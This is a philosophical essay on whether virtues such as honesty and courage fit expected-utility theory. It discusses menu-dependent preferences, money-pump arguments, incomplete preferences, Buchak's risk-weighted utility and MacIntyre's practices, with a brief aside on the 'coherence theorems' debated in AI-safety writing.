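A guest takes an apple when there are two but declines when there is only one. If her options are described simply as "an apple" and "nothing", no utility function fits both choices, because her preference between them reverses. Economists call such preferences menu-dependent, because they change with the other options available. The guest dislikes taking the last apple, so she isn't confused. A utility function can fit both choices if it distinguishes taking the last apple from taking one and leaving another, for example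 by assigning 2 to taking the last apple, 5 to having nothing, and 8 to taking an apple while leaving another.

Who does the choosing can also matter. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, describes a garden-party guest who would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair but wouldn't rush to take it himself, even though he would end up in the same chair either way. Sen thinks an account of maximising can allow for this if it lets preferences depend on the process of choosing as well as on the result.

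Bossert and Suzumura keep the guest's taste for apples unchanged and treat politeness as a constraint. They list the pairs of menus and options that a norm rules out, and require only that she choose the best of what remains. The last apple then drops out of the comparison, much as a silenced reason does for McDowell, instead of ranking below taking no apple. This seems closer to how many honest people regard forgery, but Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restriction on the list. If a norm may forbid every option except the one a person takes, her choices will always satisfy it.

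Some cases that look similar have a different explanation. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about the house from the offer of cocaine. Ordinary decision theory can handle this with probabilities, because having tea in a house where people use cocaine was always a possible outcome of accepting.

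### One for whatever she does

If theorists can redescribe outcomes whenever a choice doesn't fit, it is hard to see what choice could count against their theory. If the guest takes the last apple on Tuesday but not on Monday, they can treat an apple on Tuesday and an apple on Monday as different outcomes. If they include the whole menu in every outcome, no outcome appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict. In the most extreme version, the theorist waits to see what a person does, then assigns it a utility of 1 and everything else 0. Everyone then maximises utility, including cowards, liars and people who choose at random.

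In a 2010 online debate about whether humans have utility functions, one participant defended utility-based models with an argument that people usually present as an objection. He suggested taking any model of an agent, finding out which action it is about to produce, giving that action a utility of 1 and all others 0, and then picking the action with the highest utility. Since this works for practically any agent, he thought nothing could be wrong with utility-based models, and that they provided a common framework for comparing people with machines.

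Others rightly replied that the function is useless because one has to know what the agent will do before writing it down, so it predicts nothing and plays no part in the decision. After the accountant reports the fraud, the function assigns 1 to reporting, but if she had kept quiet, it would have assigned 1 to silence. Comparing her with an executive in these terms would show only what each of them did.

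This doesn't discredit every utility function. The polite guest's implies that she will leave the last pear too, but will take it if someone else has promised to bring more. These predictions could be false. The objection succeeds against the general claim that virtuous people maximise something, because with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, the claim is true of everybody.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed limiting this freedom by treating two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example was Maurice, the traveller whose preferences are circular unless staying at home counts as a different outcome when it means turning down the mountains out of cowardice. Cowardice may be a difference of this kind, though the day of the week normally isn't. If Maurice has no good reason to care about what he turned down, his preferences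 are circular.

Broome's rule gives the axioms some content again, but the axioms don't determine which differences justify a preference, so someone has to judge. Broome recognised this and used it against philosophers in the tradition of David Hume who think that reason can require preferences to be consistent but can't otherwise criticise them. If no preference is unreasonable in itself, Maurice can always find some difference to care about, so the consistency requirement never rules out his preferences. Williams would say it is reasonable for the accountant to care who forges an invoice, and a strict utilitarian would disagree, so the theorist has to take a side in the dispute about integrity before writing down the outcomes.

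One could avoid this by treating outcomes as different whenever the person cares about the difference, reasonably or not. This may be good enough for prediction, since we can ask Maurice about cowardice and see how he chooses when the mountains aren't dangerous. But we could then no longer claim that his consistency makes him rational. Some of his preferences would also be unobservable. He can't choose between staying at home after turning down the mountains and staying at home without having been offered them, yet completeness requires him to rank the two.

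### What no single ranking can represent

The recipe does have limits if the descriptions of outcomes stay fixed. Brown treats a moral theory as a rule that picks out the permissible options in any situation, where each option is a complete way the world could be. He counts a theory as consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of worlds always places the permissible options highest among the available options. He proves that this holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions. It must permit the same options to everyone who faces the same choice, and it must always permit at least one. If it permits one option and forbids another when both are available, it must also never permit the second when the first is available.

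The polite guest violates the last condition because she may take an apple when there are two but not when there is only one, although she has the option of taking nothing both times. Brown's own example is a theory on which an option is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best available. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96 and only the first two are permissible. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cut-off falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes permissible, but no single ranking of outcomes can produce both verdicts.

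Agent-relative rankings violate the requirement to treat everyone alike. Brown thinks that they also fail to identify a single good for everyone to maximise. Nobody has to choose between a world in which she is the accountant and one in which she is her colleague, so we can rank the two either way without changing any verdict, and many rankings fit equally well. Nathan Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, disagrees in part, arguing that a value everyone shares is consistent with rules such as the one against forging to prevent other forgeries. The dispute matters little for expected utility theory, which never required different people to share a utility function.

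Moral dilemmas are harder to build into a utility function. Suppose a nurse has promised two dying patients that she will be with them at the end, and both are dying tonight in different hospitals. She may think that whatever she does will be wrong. But any complete and transitive ranking of a finite number of options puts at least one on top, and the theory treats that option as permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier answers that theories with such dilemmas are implausible, while Martin Peterson would allow cyclic rankings, in which every option has a better alternative. Peterson's solution gives up transitivity, so no utility function can represent the ranking. A function could still match the nurse's choice of hospital, but it couldn't represent her conviction that the choice was wrong.

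### Acts that stand for something

Robert Nozick thought that expected utility left out what acts symbolise. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he describes how an act can come to stand for something else and take on some of that thing's value, which he calls symbolic utility. A person trying to lose weight may refuse one biscuit because eating it would stand for eating all the later ones. Someone may cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma because doing so expresses being a cooperative person. Nozick added symbolic utility to an act's expected utility as a separate term with its own weight, because he didn't think it had to follow the expected utility formula.

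Symbolic utility seems to fit the case of the farm boy who died instead of joining the SS. His refusal could not be expected to save anyone, but it could stand for rejecting everything the SS did. He probably wasn't thinking of symbols, though, since serving would have made him take part in the horrors he wrote about. Nozick also recognised that foolish acts can have symbolic meaning, such as compulsive hand-washing by someone who wants to be rid of guilt. Symbolic utility can therefore help describe why people do things that achieve nothing, but an act isn't virtuous just because it means a lot to the person who does it.

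### Measuring the virtue of an act

Wedgwood's *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics* keeps the mathematics of expected utility but applies it to acts instead of worlds. Acts, like people, can be just or unjust, generous or mean, and some are more unjust than others. Killing someone can also be worse than letting someone die even if the resulting worlds are equally good. Jim acts unjustly if he shoots a villager but not if he refuses, whatever Pedro does next. Wedgwood therefore doesn't have to put the injustice into the outcome or give Jim a private ranking of worlds.

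Virtues can conflict, so Wedgwood needs a way to combine them. For each virtue, he gives the best available act a score of 0 and measures how far every other act falls short, which is its degree of the corresponding vice. The expected overall vice of an act $A$ is

$$OV(A)=\sum_i\sum_w \alpha_i\,V_i(A,w)\,P(w\mid A)$$

where $w$ is a way the world might be, $V_i(A,w)$ is how much of vice $i$ the act would involve if the world were like that, $P(w\mid A)$ is the probability that the world is like that if she does $A$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that vice. There is most reason to do whatever has the lowest total.

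Wedgwood's main example comes from Lazar. Alice is about to die in an attack, and can save herself only by killing Bill, a business competitor, and using his body as a shield. She is almost certain that Bill ordered the attack. If he did, killing him doesn't violate his rights. Wedgwood counts prudence as a virtue, as most philosophers did until fairly recently, so letting Alice be killed counts against an act.

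| What Alice does | What Bill did | Probability | Injustice | Imprudence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills Bill | Nothing | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Kills Bill | Ordered the attack | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets herself die | Either | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Killing Bill has an expected vice of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and dying has an expected vice of 10, so Alice has most reason to kill him. If a theory required her to minimise the expected wrongness of her act, she would have to let herself be killed, because that is certain not to wrong anybody. Since there is nearly always some doubt about the attacker, such a theory would rule out self-defence in nearly every case.

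Wedgwood then supposes that Alice is a saint who cares more about justice and less about herself. In his illustration, killing Bill now has an expected vice of 9 and dying 8, so she has most reason to let herself die. Multiplying injustice by 9 and imprudence by 0.8 gives these totals. Different people may reasonably weight the virtues differently, within limits. An act is morally wrong only if it is morally worse than every act that comes out best on some reasonable weighting. Given what she knows, the saintly Alice would therefore do nothing wrong if she killed Bill, because a less saintly weighting favours it. The same rule could allow the man at the river to stay on the bank, without a second ranking made for the purpose.

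With the numbers in the table, Alice should kill Bill even if there is a 90 per cent chance that he is innocent, since 0.9 × 10 = 9 is still less than 10. But Wedgwood thinks she may not kill him if she has only low confidence in his guilt. The injustice of killing an innocent man therefore has to count for much more than 10. If it counted for 50, she could kill Bill only when the chance of his innocence was below 20 per cent. The only reason for choosing 50 is that it gives this more sensible result. The formula helps keep judgements about different cases consistent, but people have to make some of those judgements before they can use it.

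In a second example, a demon tells Ka'eo, who is playing darts, that if he throws and misses the bullseye, it will kill an innocent person. If he hits it, 10,000 people will get a small reward. He has a one in two chance of hitting it. A miss scores 8 for injustice and 2 for failing to help the 10,000, so throwing has an expected vice of 5. Stopping has an expected vice of 2, so he should stop. Wedgwood adds that Ka'eo would probably violate the innocent person's rights by throwing even if he hit the bullseye, because of the risk. But in Wedgwood's table, a successful throw scores 0 for injustice. If imposing the risk is itself unjust, a hit should score more than 0, and the theory needs some way to avoid counting the same danger twice.

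The approach also assumes that we can measure degrees of virtue. Wedgwood argues that people already compare differences in degree, as when they call one act much less just than another but only slightly less just than a third. Such remarks may show that some differences are bigger than others, but they are far too rough to show that a forged invoice is, say, three times as far from honesty as a misleading answer. We could try to measure injustice with gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility, but we would have to assume that a one-in-ten risk of a grave injustice can be exactly as unjust as a certain minor injustice, which is roughly what the theory is supposed to establish.

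Adding the scores is riskier still. Wedgwood assumes addition here for simplicity and defends it elsewhere. G. E. Moore warned that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and Brown leaves addition out of his definition of consequentialism for this reason. If courage is one of the virtues in the sum, a massacre that the sincere SS volunteer carries out at great personal risk is less vicious overall than the same massacre carried out in safety. Many people would deny that his courage improves the act at all. Wedgwood allows that a consideration can sometimes lose all its force. His example is a judge whose opinion would be wittier if she ruled for the prosecution, which gives her no reason to rule that way. He could treat the volunteer's courage similarly, but he would then need to know when a virtue counts before adding anything up, and knowing that is a large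 part of what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom.

### Habits and tastes

Wedgwood is inclined to count only whether an act is just, not whether it comes from a just disposition. Aristotle pointed out that people can do just things by luck. If the accountant had reported the fraud only to ruin a rival in the billing department, her report would have been equally fair to the patients, and this version of the theory would give it the same score for justice. Wedgwood leaves open a version that also counts dispositions. Unless it counts them, the theory describes virtuous acts but not what is virtuous about the people who do them.

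A more general objection is that virtues aren't tastes. Economists who want to explain generosity or fairness usually add it to a person's preferences, next to income and leisure. Yuengert (2018), in *The Problem of Virtue in Economics*, argues that this is a mistake, because virtues are "the good habits by which we choose". He thinks a virtue is a practical habit that involves reasoning, belongs to a person's character and is valuable for its own sake. A preference for fairness in an economist's model is practical only in the thin sense that it affects choices, and it has none of the other features. It follows a fixed formula, such as subtracting a set amount of utility for each pound of difference between two people's shares. A just person would notice if one of the two had cheated or was starving, and would then divide the money differently.

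A theorist can add terms for cheating and hunger to the utility function, but a just person already takes them into account. Self-control is another example. In economic models, more self-control is always better because it only helps people stick to what they prefer on reflection. But Aristotelian temperance is a mean. A temperate person enjoys food and drink as much as is reasonable, so someone who took no pleasure in them would also lack the virtue.

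Habits also affect a decision before any calculation begins. To calculate an expected utility, the accountant needs a list of options, their possible outcomes and some probabilities. She has to put these together herself, by noticing that the April deliveries are missing, asking the warehouse about them, and thinking of the regulator as someone she could write to. Fear or ambition can distort each of these steps. Yuengert observes that fear may deter a manager from properly considering a plausible but unpopular strategy. A coward could therefore maximise expected utility without error over a list that omits the brave option.

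The standard model also gives no value to choosing for oneself if the result is the same. If a friend had secretly sent the report in the accountant's name, the fraud would still have stopped, but the accountant wouldn't have done anything honest. Yuengert compares this to a lion in a zoo, which gets plenty of food and medical care but has no chance to hunt. He admits that a theorist could add a preference for making one's own choices. That would represent her desire to decide for herself, but not whether she decides well.

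In his view, economists come closest to describing virtue when they set preferences aside. Some study perseverance, conscientiousness and self-control as skills that help people do well at school and at work. Like virtues, these are habits that parents can teach, and it makes sense to ask whether a person should try to acquire them. They differ from virtues because these economists value them only for their results, and an executive could use all three to run a fraud.

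A defender of the utility function can accept most of this. A habit produces choices, and a function can describe the choices without describing the habit. Yuengert doesn't ask economists to give up their models either, saying that it is no criticism of the eye to observe that it cannot hear. But his objection undermines the hope that we could learn what honesty is from a good enough utility function. Two people could share the function, one because she understands why patients shouldn't pay for missing wheelchairs and the other because she has memorised a table of penalties. They would choose differently as soon as they met a case that the table didn't cover.

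In *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik*, Nida-Rümelin (2005) attributes the problem to how decision theorists describe acts. Suppose a woman can bring about one of three states of the world, but can get the one she likes most only by stealing. She chooses her second favorite instead. Standard decision theory identifies an act with the probabilities of its consequences, so if she prefers the first state, she must prefer the theft. Her refusal to steal then looks irrational, which Nida-Rümelin considers unacceptable.

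A consequentialiser would count the theft as part of the first state. Nida-Rümelin instead lets her rank acts separately from states of the world. She can prefer the state that the theft would bring about and still prefer not to steal, without either ranking being circular or inconsistent. A utility function can then represent her preferences among acts. He concludes that people who follow moral rules maximise "subjective value", even though they don't try to produce the best consequences. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version of decision theory already allows this, because it doesn't assume a sharp division between acts and their consequences.

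This fits the accountant better than the other proposals. She can wish that someone would expose the other ten frauds and still not want to forge the invoice that would do it, without thinking of her own clean record as one more good result. But the numbers now only summarise preferences that she has for other reasons, and they can do so only if her preferences among acts are complete. Nida-Rümelin argues that they must be, because she can't avoid acting and whatever she does reveals a preference. But she had to take one of the jobs when she was deciding between the school and the charity, and taking it didn't show that she preferred it.

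## Whether rationality requires having a utility function

If the accountant can't rank her two job offers, no single utility function represents her preferences, and many decision theorists would conclude that she is not fully rational. This view of rationality also makes the objection from virtue look threatening. If rational people always maximise expected utility, and brave or honest people sometimes don't, then courage and honesty are sometimes irrational. The best-known argument that rational people must maximise expected utility is that a clever trader could take money from anyone who violates the axioms and give nothing in return.

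### The dean's three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a dean who offers a man a full professorship at $5,000. The man would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because that pays so much better. He would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant professor, because the post has more prestige for slightly less money, and he would rather be a full professor than an associate professor for the same reason. For a $20 bribe each time, the dean lets him swap the full professorship for the assistant professorship, then swap that for the associate professorship, and finally swap that for the full professorship. The man now has his original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer him the same swaps again.

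Philosophers call this a money pump. In its simple form, it works only on people who don't look ahead. If the man knows which offers are coming, he can see that accepting the second swap will lead him to accept the third, which would leave him where he started but $60 poorer. He would rather be an assistant professor who has paid $20, so he stops after the first swap.

*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, which Gustafsson wrote with Wlodek Rabinowicz, describes a pump that works even on people who look ahead. Suppose the dean announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the meeting. The man works out what he would do, starting from the last offer.

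| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap for the assistant's post, free | assistant | full professor | accept |
| Second: swap for the associate's post, free | associate | assistant, since he would accept the third offer | accept |
| First: pay $20 to end the meeting | full professor, $20 poorer | associate, since he would accept the second offer | accept |

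He pays $20 to keep a contract he could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. By adding more rounds, Gustafsson can make him pay over a million dollars. Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter that no real dean behaves like this, because whether a person is rational can't depend on whom he happens to meet. So Gustafsson takes the possible loss as a sign that something is already wrong with the man's preferences.

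The money pump argument assumes that when the man considers an offer, only what he can still get should affect his choice. He can remember everything, as long as what he remembers gives him no reason to choose differently. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, is therefore slightly unfair when it objects that the argument treats people as if they had no memory. The assumption is still substantial, because he would lose nothing if he planned to refuse all three offers and kept to his plan, as McClennen's resolute chooser would.

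Gustafsson replies that by the third offer the man prefers the assistant's post, so keeping to the plan would mean choosing against his own preference. If the man says he cares about keeping to his plans, Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because having adopted a plan is no reason to carry it out.

Gustafsson can allow the nephew to care about his promise to his dying aunt, because she relied on it. But a woman who has given twenty years to a cause may think that those years give her a reason to see it through, even if she never promised anyone she would. Gustafsson would probably call them a sunk cost. He admits that restricting what people may care about goes beyond a purely formal decision theory. His defence of consistency therefore depends partly on a view about which reasons are good, and people with integrity may not share that view.

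### Losing a pay rise

Cyclic preferences are the easiest to criticize as irrational, but the accountant's preferences are incomplete, not cyclic. Suppose the school offers her £30,000 and then raises its offer to £31,000. She prefers the higher salary, but can't rank the charity job against teaching at either salary.

She accepts the school's offer of £31,000. The charity then asks her to join it, and she agrees, since she doesn't prefer teaching. Later the school offers her the same post again at £30,000, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer the charity. She has never taken a job she liked less than the one she was giving up, yet she has lost £1,000 a year.

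Unlike the professor, she could easily have avoided the loss. The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that people like her should never take an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. She turned down teaching at £31,000 when she joined the charity, so she should now refuse to teach for £30,000. Staying at the charity doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the lower-paid teaching job to it.

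Thornley argues that the policy never requires people to act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and they know which choices are coming. If it did, someone who had turned down X would have to choose Z over Y, even though she prefers Y to Z, because Y is worse than X. But by transitivity, X is also better than Z. She would have seen in advance that turning down X could only lead to something worse, so she would have kept X.

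John Wentworth has proposed the simpler policy of trading only for something you prefer to what you have. This would also have stopped the accountant from losing her pay rise, but it can stop her from getting one. If she is teaching for £30,000 and can reach the £31,000 post only by working at the charity first, she will never move.

### Whether there are coherence theorems

In 2023 Thornley argued that the "coherence theorems" often invoked by writers on AI safety do not exist. These theorems were supposed to prove that any system that does not maximise expected utility would be open to exploitation, which was why these writers believed that advanced AI systems would maximise it.

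Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem nor the statistician Leonard Savage's version, which derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences, has anything to do with exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, since they show that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, but they don't restrict what people prefer. The complete class theorem shows that, under certain conditions, any policy that no other policy beats in every possible situation maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

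One critic replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, and gave a short proof that an agent must have transitive preferences if nobody can pump money out of it. The proof describes the agent by the price it would pay for each possible swap. As the critic acknowledged, this assumes completeness, so the proof doesn't help against the accountant. The critic agreed with Thornley that completeness is doubtful, but thought others had already made the point.

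Gustafsson has an argument for completeness that tries to force the accountant to lose money. Suppose she has the teaching job at £31,000 and knows that she will get up to four offers, each of which ends the trading if she accepts it:

1. Pay £100 and keep the teaching job.
2. Pay £200 and keep the teaching job.
3. Move to the charity.
4. Move to the charity on a salary £100 lower.

At the fourth offer, she chooses between the charity on the lower salary and keeping the teaching job for nothing. None of these sums is big enough to let her rank teaching against the charity, so she might do either. If she refuses the third offer, she might therefore end up at the charity on the lower salary, which is worse than accepting, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to accepting. Gustafsson thinks she should accept the third offer as a precaution. At the second offer, her choice is then between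 teaching with £200 less and the charity, which she can't rank, so again she might do either. If she refuses the first offer, she might therefore end up paying £200 instead of £100, with no chance of anything she prefers. So she pays £100 for a job she could have kept for nothing by refusing all four offers.

Thornley's policy blocks this argument at the fourth offer. By then she has turned down the charity at its full salary, so she won't accept it at a lower one. She can refuse every offer and teach for £31,000.

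Gustafsson answers that the better charity post is gone by the fourth offer. Nothing about her remaining options makes it irrational to take the lower salary, so the irrational step must be refusing the third offer. He also thinks that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person does afterwards, so refusing the third offer is irrational even if she then keeps her teaching job. This is hard to believe, because if she knows she will follow her policy, and does, she loses nothing and never acts against a preference. The argument works only if what she has turned down can't give her any reason to refuse the lower salary, and people who follow the policy deny that.

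A better reply to Thornley is that people who follow the policy gradually come to behave as if their preferences were complete. Each option they turn down rules out some later choices, so an observer might eventually be unable to tell the accountant from someone whose preferences are complete. Thornley accepts that this would happen once she had turned down a wide enough range of options, but thinks it might take a very long time or never happen.

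Gustafsson assumes completeness in his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the full version of independence. His argument against cycles doesn't need it. So if Thornley is right, the accountant should still avoid circular preferences, but these arguments don't show that she must have a utility function.

The argument for continuity also has its own weakness. Suppose a man cares so much about never betraying a friend that he would pay £50 to remove any risk of doing so, however small. A trader could charge him £50 to remove a one-in-a-billion risk that would almost certainly never have led to a betrayal. But the man does get a tiny reduction in risk for his money, and Gustafsson admits that paying for almost nothing is less clearly irrational than paying for nothing.

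### Buchak on risk

Lara Buchak thinks people can rationally violate the independence axiom because they may care about risk in a way that expected utility theory doesn't allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who would both rather have one cup of coffee for certain than toss a coin for two cups or none. The first can't tolerate more than one cup. The second would enjoy another cup just as much, but doesn't want to risk having none. Expected utility theory has to represent both as getting less from the second cup, although only the first person does.

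The French economist Maurice Allais described a more famous problem in 1953. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 times the utility of $1 million to be more than 0.1 times the utility of $5 million, and the second requires it to be less.

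In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014), Buchak proposes that the weight of an outcome should depend on its position in the gamble as well as its probability. If $x_1$ is the worst outcome and $x_n$ the best, the risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble is

$$REU=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i)\,[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})]$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of getting $x_i$ or better. The function $r$ measures how much the person cares about improvements that happen only if she is lucky. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, an improvement with a one-in-two chance gets only a quarter of its full weight. With this second function, and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, the formula produces both of the common preferences:

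| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |

The theory also gives a new explanation for why some people stay on the riverbank. For the man who values the child's life at 60, going in had an expected utility of 110 and staying had 100. If his drowning and the child's survival are independent and $r(p)=p^2$, going in is worth only 83.8 under the theory, so he stays. He cares about the child as much as a man who goes in, but gives more weight to the worst cases. If Buchak is right, both men can be rational. According to Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preferences and denies only that it is necessary.

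In a series of blog posts ending with *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that such people's preferences don't match their own estimates of how valuable their acts are. The man's best estimate of the value of going in is 110, yet he prefers an option worth 100. Buchak can answer that this estimate is an average, and that a man who will face the river only once may care about more than the average. Defenders of expected utility can also redescribe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may involve regret, so it needn't have the same utility as winning nothing in an ordinary lottery. But this reply risks making the theory trivial, and some people might have the same preferences without expecting any regret.

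A more serious problem is that people who follow Buchak's theory can disagree with their later selves. Suppose the woman whose utilities are in the table has an 89 per cent chance of winning $1 million outright, and otherwise will choose between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, she wants to choose the certain million, because that plan is worth 1 to her and the plan to gamble is worth 0.9901. But if she has to choose, the gamble is worth about 1.65 to her and the million only 1, so she will gamble. She would therefore pay a small amount beforehand to have someone remove the option to gamble, although she could get the same result for free by choosing the million. Resolute people can avoid this loss by keeping to their plans, but they have to explain, as the professor did, why a plan should matter once they would prefer to abandon it.

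### A coherent coward

Even if every money-pump argument succeeds, none of them shows that anyone should be brave. Suppose two men see a child drowning in a river, and one values the child's life at 5 while the other values it at 500. Both have complete and transitive preferences and satisfy the other axioms, so a money pump can't exploit either of them. The first man lets the child drown and the second goes in even at terrible odds, yet they are equally rational by the standard of coherence.

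Gustafsson describes expected utility theory as a structural requirement, one about how preferences fit together. But he has to discuss what people may care about when he considers Maurice, a traveller who can escape circular preferences by distinguishing two ways of staying at home. If Maurice distinguishes them, nobody can offer him all the trades that a money pump needs, because he can't choose between the mountains and "staying at home when the only alternative was Rome".

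Gustafsson answers that Maurice may reasonably care about whether he is being a coward, but not about which alternatives are on offer. Someone could offer him a choice between the mountains and staying at home in which staying at home would not be cowardly. If he still chose the mountains, his preferences would be circular and a trader could exploit him. Like Broome's rule, this answer relies on a judgement about which differences matter. It also gives no reason to condemn cowardice, since the dean could not exploit a man who preferred to be a coward and ranked everything else consistently with that.

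If rationality requires coherent preferences, most virtuous people can meet that requirement. The farm boy who died rather than join the SS could have had coherent preferences. The requirement conflicts only with particular ideas of virtue, such as giving one value absolute priority or refusing to rank two ways of life.

### Why preferences should obey the axioms

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood criticises the neo-Humean view that rational people maximise the expected satisfaction of their preferences, whatever those are. He asks what preferences would have to be for the axioms to apply to them, and considers three things that "preferring" might mean.

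If preferring one thing to another means liking it more, there is no reason to expect a person's preferences to form a consistent ranking. Likes respond to one aspect of a thing at a time, so they can conflict without being irrational. For example, you can enjoy a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous.

Preferring might instead mean choosing, or being ready to choose if the occasion arises. Wedgwood replies with the case of someone who can't rank a career in the army against one in the church. If these are the only options, either is eligible. If the army also offers a similar career with $500 more pay, the original army career is no longer eligible, but the church still is. On this interpretation, the person now prefers the church to the original army career, although neither career has changed. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each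 career the same utility whatever the other options are.

The last possibility is that preferring one option means judging it to be better. If we identify preferences with expectations of goodness, they will obey the coherence axioms. Someone who thinks an option equally likely to be good to degree 0 or degree 10 expects it to be good to degree 5, and rankings based on such expectations are automatically transitive. But then her judgements about what is good guide her choices, and utility isn't needed to guide them. Wedgwood concludes that rational people maximise expected "choiceworthiness", a kind of value rather than a measure of what they happen to want.

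Wedgwood's list may leave out Hausman's all-things-considered ranking. Wedgwood says he can't see how this differs from a judgement about value, but the two do seem to differ in some ordinary cases. A man may consider everything that matters to him and settle on blue curtains instead of green without believing that blue is better. But if such a ranking isn't an estimate of anything, it isn't obvious why it must satisfy independence, so the neo-Humean still needs an argument such as the money pump.

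Wedgwood admits that for any ordinary kind of good, it seems rational to prefer 100 units for certain to a coin toss between 0 and 201. He therefore has to define choiceworthiness partly as whatever rational people maximise the expectation of. Until he says more about what makes an option choiceworthy, the accountant can't use his theory to find out whether to report the fraud.

Wedgwood also doubts that anyone could have complete preferences, because the standard proofs require a ranking of infinitely many prospects and human minds are finite. Gustafsson answers that a preference is only a disposition to rank two things if you compare them, much as a pocket calculator can add any two numbers within its range without storing all the answers. So a finite mind could have complete preferences, but the accountant has spent weeks comparing her two jobs and still hasn't ranked them.

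### Taking the means to one's ends

A Humean might give up the axioms and keep the more modest claim that reason requires people only to take the means to whatever they want. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), and Jean Hampton, in *The Authority of Reason* (1998), argue that desire can't explain even this requirement.

Korsgaard describes Howard, a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections to live past fifty. He refuses because he has a horror of needles. He seems to be making a mistake. But if his end is whatever he wants most at the moment, then his end is to avoid the needles, and refusing is a good means to it. On this view nobody could fail to take the means to their ends, and a requirement that nobody can violate doesn't guide anyone. Korsgaard concludes that Howard can be making a mistake only if he has committed himself to living longer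 in a way that binds him even when he wants something else more.

Hampton thinks the requirement to take the means to our ends applies to people whatever they want. If we told Howard that he should take the means to his ends because he wants to get what he wants, we would only be appealing to another desire. If he doesn't see why he should take the means to satisfy his first desire, he won't see why he should do so for this one. Many philosophers reject moral requirements because they find it mysterious that anything could bind us regardless of our desires. Hampton replies that they already rely on one such requirement.

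Humeans can partly answer Korsgaard. Wanting to live longer involves a general tendency to take the means to living longer, and a tendency can sometimes fail. Howard may want to live past fifty more than he wants to avoid the needles, but panic when he sees one. He is like the man who decides he ought to go into the river and then can't make himself do it. This explains how Howard can fail to do what he most wants, but Korsgaard can still ask why the failure is a mistake and not just something that happened to him.

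James Dreier, who is sympathetic to Hume, accepts that no desire could supply the requirement. In a 1997 paper on Humean doubts about morality, he argues that it has a special status, because someone who didn't accept it couldn't be moved by any reason that depends on her desires. The same isn't true of a requirement to be just, since a person who cares nothing for justice can still act for other reasons. This is probably the best Humean answer, but it gives up the idea that every requirement of reason depends on desire. A Humean who accepts it can therefore no longer reject requirements of justice merely because they apply to people who don't care about justice.

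## Accounts of value and virtue that do without the rational-agent model

Even the modest requirement to take the means to one's ends assumes that people have ends first and then look for actions that serve them. Some philosophers think this assumption gets much of human life wrong. A friend who listens to you for an hour has a reason to listen, but she isn't using the conversation to produce friendship. If many of our reasons are like hers, a theory of the virtues may not need to begin with a utility function.

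### Practices and internal goods

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre begins with shared activities. He imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who loves sweets but has no wish to learn the game. He offers the child fifty cents' worth of sweets for playing and another fifty for winning. As long as the child plays only for sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes the child will come to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as analytical skill and strategic imagination, because a child who plays for those goods defeats only himself by cheating.

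MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with internal goods and its own standards of excellence. Chess, farming and physics are practices, but noughts and crosses isn't. People can get a practice's internal goods only by taking part in it or a similar activity, and they need some experience of it to judge those goods. Sweets, money and fame are external goods, because a chess player could get them in other ways. A virtue is a quality that people need in order to achieve internal goods. Physicists need honesty, for example, because one who invents her data may win a prize without discovering anything.

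This view fits the accountant who reported her company's fraud. Her salary was an external good, whereas accurate accounts are part of what accounting is for. MacIntyre thought that practices depend on institutions, such as companies, that deal in money and power. He thought the people in a practice need virtues like courage and honesty to keep those institutions from corrupting it.

However, people can pursue internal goods in a terrible cause, and the sincere SS volunteer may have found some in soldiering. MacIntyre admitted that there might be evil practices, and added that virtues must also support a person's search for the good over a whole life, and the traditions in which people conduct that search. His account must rely mainly on these additions to avoid counting the volunteer as virtuous, and they are much vaguer than the example of chess.

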